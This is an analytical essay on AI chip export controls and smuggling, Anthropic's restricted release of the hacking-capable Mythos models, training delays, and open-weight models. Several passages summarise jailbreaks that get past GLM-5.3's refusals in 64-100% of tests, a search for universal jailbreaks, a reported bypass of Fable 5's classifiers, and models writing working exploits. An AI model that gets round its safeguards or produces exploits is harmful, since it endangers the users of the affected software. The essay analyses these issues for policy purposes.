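The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate varies eightfold across that range. The second method draws on CNAS's model, as does a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates agree fairly well, but because they are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

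The publicly alleged smuggling cases alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch says that is about a quarter of what China lawfully imported or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. On the median estimate, smugglers therefore added 55 H100-equivalents for every 100 from those sources, with a range of 24 to 133.

Calculating leakage also requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese buyers would otherwise have owned a fifth of that total, the controls denied them about 3.2 million, and smuggling replaced 21% of the loss. If they would have owned a tenth, smuggling replaced 66%. Both percentages leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

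Smuggled chips cost more than the maker charges, whereas resold access to Claude costs less. Epoch puts the black-market price of chips at up to twice the maker's, so an H100 that sells for $25,000 elsewhere might cost a Chinese buyer $50,000. The lawful alternative, the H20, still cost more for the same computing power. Before the April 2025 restriction, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, because the chip has fast memory, but a company that wanted to train a model had a strong incentive to buy from a smuggler.

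### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, so its estimate depends heavily on how those cases turn out.

The larger case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that its employees helped send $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers forwarded most of them to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, many of them B200s, which China can't get lawfully. One broker has pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

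A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch found that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment that makes this possibility less likely. It alleges that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The charges add to earlier allegations about Super Micro computers (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Epoch had treated the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases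 as separate, so if they overlap, its list may count some chips twice.

Smaller cases are easier to prove. The plea deal in the Hao Global case indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company over $300 million of servers allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

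Prosecution probably deters sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal, less than it deters Americans with careers to lose. BIS has also had little money for enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

Another gap is that a sale inside the United States isn't an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS investigation, which found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Those later deals may need a licence, but by then the manufacturer no longer controls the chips.

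### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a chip that never enters China. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese customer use chips that BIS would have refused to ship to that customer. Megaspeed built its business this way, filling data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and selling the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

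Renting computing power is easier to police than smuggling chips, though both can get around the controls. A data centre's operator can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off, as with a hosted model, but a chip smuggled to Shenzhen is beyond the supplier's control. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for this reason against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access. They expected a ban to be hard to enforce, to take business from American cloud companies, and to push China towards its own chips or other countries' data centres.

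They proposed checks modelled on those that banks carry out:

1. The government sets a threshold, in total computing operations, high enough to leave ordinary customers alone, and revises it as training methods improve.
2. A provider verifies the identity of any customer that reaches the threshold and looks for signs of fraud.
3. It keeps records and reports customers that match a high-risk profile drawn up by the government.
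4. The government can order it to deny service to particular customers.
5. Providers share information with one another, under government guidance on how to do so without breaking antitrust law.

The threshold would be fairly easy to apply because providers already bill by the chip-hour. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit operations does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 1,000 of them running for 30 days do about 10^24 operations. The fifth step matters because if a customer splits this work equally among ten providers, each provider sees only a tenth of it.

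A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses more easily than it can establish what the computing is for. Billing records don't show what a customer is computing, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves the provider relying on what the customer says. A shell company with a plausible story and clean papers might pass the provider's checks. Egan and Heim also left out the computing used to run finished models, so a military that only wanted to run one could stay below a threshold designed for training.

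In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The department could also have restricted particular customers or countries. The draft set no minimum size for the identity checks, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, and covered much more than AI computing. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it extended to proxy services and systems that look up web addresses.

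The Commerce Department had not finalised its proposed rule for cloud providers by March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then, President Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the rule's AI-training reporting requirement, but an order from his first term still called for the customer identity checks.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses the rental gap, by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a January 2026 article by the data-centre contractor Introl. However, the restriction on rentals came from a BIS regulation in November.

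### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The limit for "significant" computing is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as a single network count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

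Most chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks they may be diverted. American-owned operators are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule in effect requires a chip supplier to check its customer's customers. It is stricter towards Chinese companies than Egan and Heim's proposal, because they can trigger it without doing anything suspicious, but it is looser in other ways. Morrison Foerster's account mentions no duty on rival operators to pool their records, so a customer that spreads its work across unconnected companies may be hard to spot. And because the rule applies to exports and transfers, it doesn't clearly cover a Chinese customer renting chips that never left the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered.

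The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have been reluctant to issue its remote-access rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Earlier, the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 chip sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. When agencies disagree, whether a state refuses can depend on which agency controls the licences.

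CNAS favours another remedy, software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip isn't in China. The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would require such location checks, but CNAS argues that BIS could already make them a condition of export licences. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales don't include them. Location checks would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't affect rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

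### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Supporters of the controls argue that building the best models takes enormous computing power, so a country with fewer chips will fall behind. Chinese developers depended on foreign hardware. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

Epoch's figures suggest that the controls limited supply. China's legally imported, domestic and smuggled chips totaled about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8–9% of the world total. Without the smuggled chips, its share would have been 5–6%. China's low share may partly reflect lower investment by its companies, but they were paying black-market prices and renting chips in Malaysia, which they probably would not have done if they had all the computing power they wanted.

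It is harder to tell how much this weakened their models. A laboratory short of chips can save computing power by copying a rival's abilities, as Anthropic says several did with Claude.

Opponents of the controls argue that Chinese developers learned to get more out of each chip because chips were scarce. Their best-known example is DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. This is good evidence of efficient engineering, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could do without advanced American chips, because the H800 could do about as many operations a second as an H100 and was legal to export to China until October 2023. Chinese companies' demand for computing was still growing in late 2026, so greater efficiency hadn't removed their need for more chips.

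The other objection is that refusing to sell creates a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that American companies should compete in China to hold back their rivals there. He had an obvious commercial interest, but a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and supply responds to demand over a long enough period.

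Events in 2026 support Huang's worry about export controls, but not his remedy of allowing sales. After the US allowed H200 sales to China, the Chinese government limited imports of the chips, so American chipmakers didn't regain their market there. Years of controls may have persuaded the Chinese government that it couldn't rely on foreign chips. But it had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and might have protected its chipmakers even without the controls.

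Chinese chipmakers have not replaced Nvidia yet. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also made some of Huawei's AI chips. CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation over the Huawei chips. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC.

Beijing's import limits are a refusal by the buyer. If the reported 600,000 H200s are really in Hong Kong, letting them in would give China about a third more computing power than it had at the end of 2025. That increase is nearly as much as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by then.

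## Limited release of models with strong hacking ability

Export controls slow down developers in other countries, but an American developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation has to worry about rivals at home, which have plenty of chips and are building similar models. Anthropic faced this problem on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations. According to WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

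### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking. According to Quartz (2026), the company said Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers. The model found previously unknown flaws in real open-source programs. Anthropic said the model could also write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users hadn't yet patched. This is a problem for defenders because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

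Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

The UK's AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

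In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many models already on sale can find flaws in large numbers, but says Mythos Preview was better at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. The two positions may therefore be closer than they look. But if Schneier is right, Anthropic withheld less capability than it thought.

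### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic supplied the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that began with about 50 organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google. Google competes with Anthropic in AI but also maintains software that billions of people use.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

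In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

On 2 June Anthropic said it lacked safeguards that would stop attackers without getting in the way of legitimate security work. The safeguards it released with Fable 5 were much cruder than that, so the release was less of a change of mind than it looks. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, which it had accepted in order to release the model quickly.

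Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department issued an order against Fable and Mythos. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order arose from concern about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow.

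Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations can apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme for security teams or one for life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 starts at 20% less than Mythos 5.

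OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI's models refused members' security requests less often, but OpenAI still forbade members to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. OpenAI's approach reaches more of the small firms and volunteers who also need to find flaws.

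Anthropic may end up with a similar system, because it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It could examine 200 partners individually, but vetting hundreds of thousands would start to look like the ordinary customer checks that Claude's resellers get around. A headline in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, so even the small programme may have leaked.

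### How long the ability stayed scarce

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government presumably saw similar risks in the two models. If so, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was less than three months.

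Later scores also suggest that Anthropic's lead is short. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each company used its own set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it puts OpenAI about one version behind. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which isn't a Mythos model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. An ability that Anthropic had reserved for 50 partners in April had therefore spread to its other models, which it now has to guard as well.

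A rival's success doesn't help an attacker if the rival also restricts access. Attackers gain access when somebody releases such a model without safeguards that work. The earliest plausible date for that is 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement, when Fable 5 came out and anyone could start looking for a way around its classifiers. The latest date probably depends on Chinese developers, several of which publish open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by some months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the limited release gave defenders roughly two months to a year.

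### What defenders repaired

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

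Between those dates, maintainers patched just over 3 flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The figures cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it had stopped counting many duplicates by November, so the real growth in reports was probably larger than the table shows.

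Too few people are available to review and patch the flaws that AI models find. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed as real, so the models' accuracy isn't causing the delay. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

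Companies that maintain their own code can fix flaws faster. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Nobody has published how many they fixed, but Mozilla alone fixed more than twice as many flaws as all the open-source maintainers in the May count. Other companies used Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Having staff dedicated to fixing the code seems to matter at least as much as having the strongest model.

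Schneier thought it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and he objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the data. Anthropic now publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from its details. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed its account of the flaw since publishing the hash, but not that users have installed the patch.

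Maintainers had patched roughly 150 of the reported open-source flaws if the delay ended on 9 June, and over 600 if it lasted into November. Most of the reported flaws were still unpatched in either case, so the delay probably helped mainly large companies with their own security teams, and did much less for a hospital that relies on a volunteer's code.

### A promise to pause, and a six-week delay

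A developer that withholds a finished model can still train a stronger one. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

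This argument is a version of "if I don't, someone else will", with the added claim that someone else will do it worse. It is harder to dismiss from a frontier AI developer than from a spyware vendor, because a frontier developer can influence how others behave and may lose that influence if it falls behind. But the conclusion also suits the company's business, and Glover's warning about people who convince themselves that their own acts make no difference applies to AI developers too.

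Nine months later Anthropic held back anyway. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out his proposals for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing by itself:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
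- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. They weren't yet good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, may explain some of the rise. Still, investors don't seem to have punished the company for holding back, which makes it harder for other developers to say that their shareholders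 would never allow them to do the same.

It's reasonable to ask whether the training delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's original schedule, but the company has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to find out whether the delay is real.

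Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead. He hopes instead that rivals will copy Anthropic, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it a few times. This may work for practices that take little effort to copy, but a rival that copies a training delay loses six weeks and has to trust that others will delay too.

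### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. On the median estimate, about 94% of the training delay does not carry over into a delay in dangerous capabilities.

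The number comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe their preferred way of setting it up:

1. They estimate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.
2. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If engineers now work at twice their unaided speed, they will work at 3 times that speed after one doubling, 5 times after two and 9 times after three.
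3. They extend this trend until a company would sooner lose its human engineers than its AI coding tools. This tells them how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better methods) AI needs to automate coding.
4. The model then simulates what happens as AI takes over more of the research and helps produce its own successors.

One can estimate a policy's effect by comparing the dates on which a capability arrives with and without the policy. The six-week training delay has little effect because Anthropic continues its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models during the delay, so the run will presumably start late but with a better design.

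The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and reports that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because each late model also slows work on the next one. The delay is limited because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, and it is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay.

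All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on how much AI is speeding up research, which is hard to measure. In August the group said its forecasts had barely changed. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasts that change this much in three months are too unstable to determine whether the delay is worth two days or ten.

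The estimate of 2 to 3 days also measures only how much later the capabilities arrive. It leaves out the pause in general release and any effect on what other developers and lawmakers do. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than when it finishes the next model.

That last effect could outweigh the direct one even if it were small. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of such a law by 5 percentage points, it would add three days to the expected delay, as much as the whole training delay. Nobody knows whether it did. The example could also lead a rival to speed up, if the rival saw a chance to catch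 up.

OpenAI has at least shown interest in slowing down with other developers. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss figures. He welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, such as how to write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limits on loss would help but that developers could game them, for example by training a very capable model that has a high loss.

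Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would make its own promise. A developer that doubted its rivals' promises would face the same choice Anthropic faced in February. Customers have already brought an antitrust suit over AI leaders' support for slowing development.

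## Open-weight models and refusals that cannot be enforced

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, the company could take both models offline within hours. A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the files from its own website, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep running the model and sharing copies.

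### What the developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a hole in them, or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training remains in the weights. But the refusals depend on parameters that the user now controls, and AISI says that users can often reverse the training easily.

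GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026 under its international name, Z.ai, shows how little protection may remain. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. An attacker running a private copy can leave out the first two safeguards, and the third seems to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according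 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Spyware makers keep more control over what they have sold than developers keep over open-weight models, because Pegasus and Graphite depend on updates from their makers, while a downloaded model needs none. The model's hacking ability may become less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but any help it gives with biology will be as good in ten years as it is now.

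*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai chose the MIT licence for GLM-5.3, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights. A stricter licence would have let Z.ai sue a company that broke the terms, but it would have done little to deter an anonymous attacker. The main remaining barrier is hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of four H100s, and a criminal group could rent those. People with only an ordinary graphics card have to wait longer, until a smaller model is as capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for such a card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

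### How long closed developers' restrictions can matter

A closed developer's refusal to supply a capability delays everyone else only until somebody releases a comparable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that lag in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

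In October, Lee and Barry (2026) published a similar Epoch AI comparison for cybersecurity alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch's capability index that combines cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By mid-October those two models were about seven and six months old. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

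| Open-weight model | Weights public | Compared on | Closed models it matched | Lag at release | Lag later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 (February) or Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4–7 months | |
| GLM-5.3 | late August 2026 | Hacking | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | about 5 months | 6–7 months in mid-October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | General ability | Fable 5.1 (September) | 64 days | 93 days on 3 December |
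| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | General ability | Fable 5 (June) | 175 days | 177 days on 3 December |

The estimates of three months and of six or seven differ partly because they were made at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Epoch measured it seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released and before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed. GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind at release.

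Tests by two government laboratories give little support to one possible explanation for the rest, that open-weight models are worse at hacking than at other things. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found a gap of four months on 70 short hacking tasks, and nearly seven months on simulated attacks on whole networks. It had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap is closing. Epoch AI's general index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it found in October 2025.

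Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the test's questions can also end up in the training data by accident.

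Suppose that in January every closed developer has a model with some hacking ability and refuses to supply that ability. By Epoch's estimate, people could download a model with the same ability by July or August, and the refusals would then no longer keep anyone from getting it. Measuring from GLM-5.3's release moves that date up to about June.

This may be slightly pessimistic, because most of the lags come from models that anyone could buy, so Chinese laboratories could study them and train on their answers, a method called distillation. If nobody supplies the ability, they have no answers to copy. Mythos Preview is the closest available test. Six months after Anthropic restricted it, Epoch still put GLM-5.3 five points below it. But Fasano and colleagues already treat GLM-5.3 as the kind of model Anthropic had worried about, and its weights came out about 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

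*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had made the question of who should have Mythos moot. That goes too far if defenders can use five months to fix things, though many evidently couldn't.

Open-weight substitutes are cheap, unlike smuggled chips. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2. The figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, was $1.19.

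### The argument over release

Much of the case for open weights is about who controls the software people depend on. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anybody. The developer can't change or retire the downloaded copy, so a product built on one in June 2026 would have kept working after the order that took Fable offline. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, also need weights because they study what happens inside a model.

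Open-weight models also hold down prices. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which openly favours open-weight models, adds that they serve users whom no large vendor would bother with, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance urged American lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to these models.

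Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools for defence, not just the organisations that a few closed companies select. Project Glasswing mostly missed these developers and teams. But the open-source maintainers who received Claude's findings were short of time to fix flaws, and a better tool for finding more flaws won't help much with that.

Attackers need to find only one unfixed flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether a model could exploit flaws in Firefox, whose maintainers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch ran the test in a controlled setting, and a real attacker would still have to lure somebody to a malicious website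 and make use of the access.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, emphasizes these remaining steps. Earlier in the autumn, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A rush of critical flaws followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". On 30 October he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead.

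The rush of disclosures doesn't settle the matter, because defenders with closed models find flaws too, and a disclosure often means that somebody is repairing the flaw. Lambert argues more broadly that open-weight models speed up an existing problem, which people can manage, if imperfectly. This is plausible for software, where a patch can reach millions of users in days, but much less reassuring for biological weapons, where a vaccine would take months at best. Somebody could therefore accept Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3 and still oppose releasing a model with equally strong abilities in biology.

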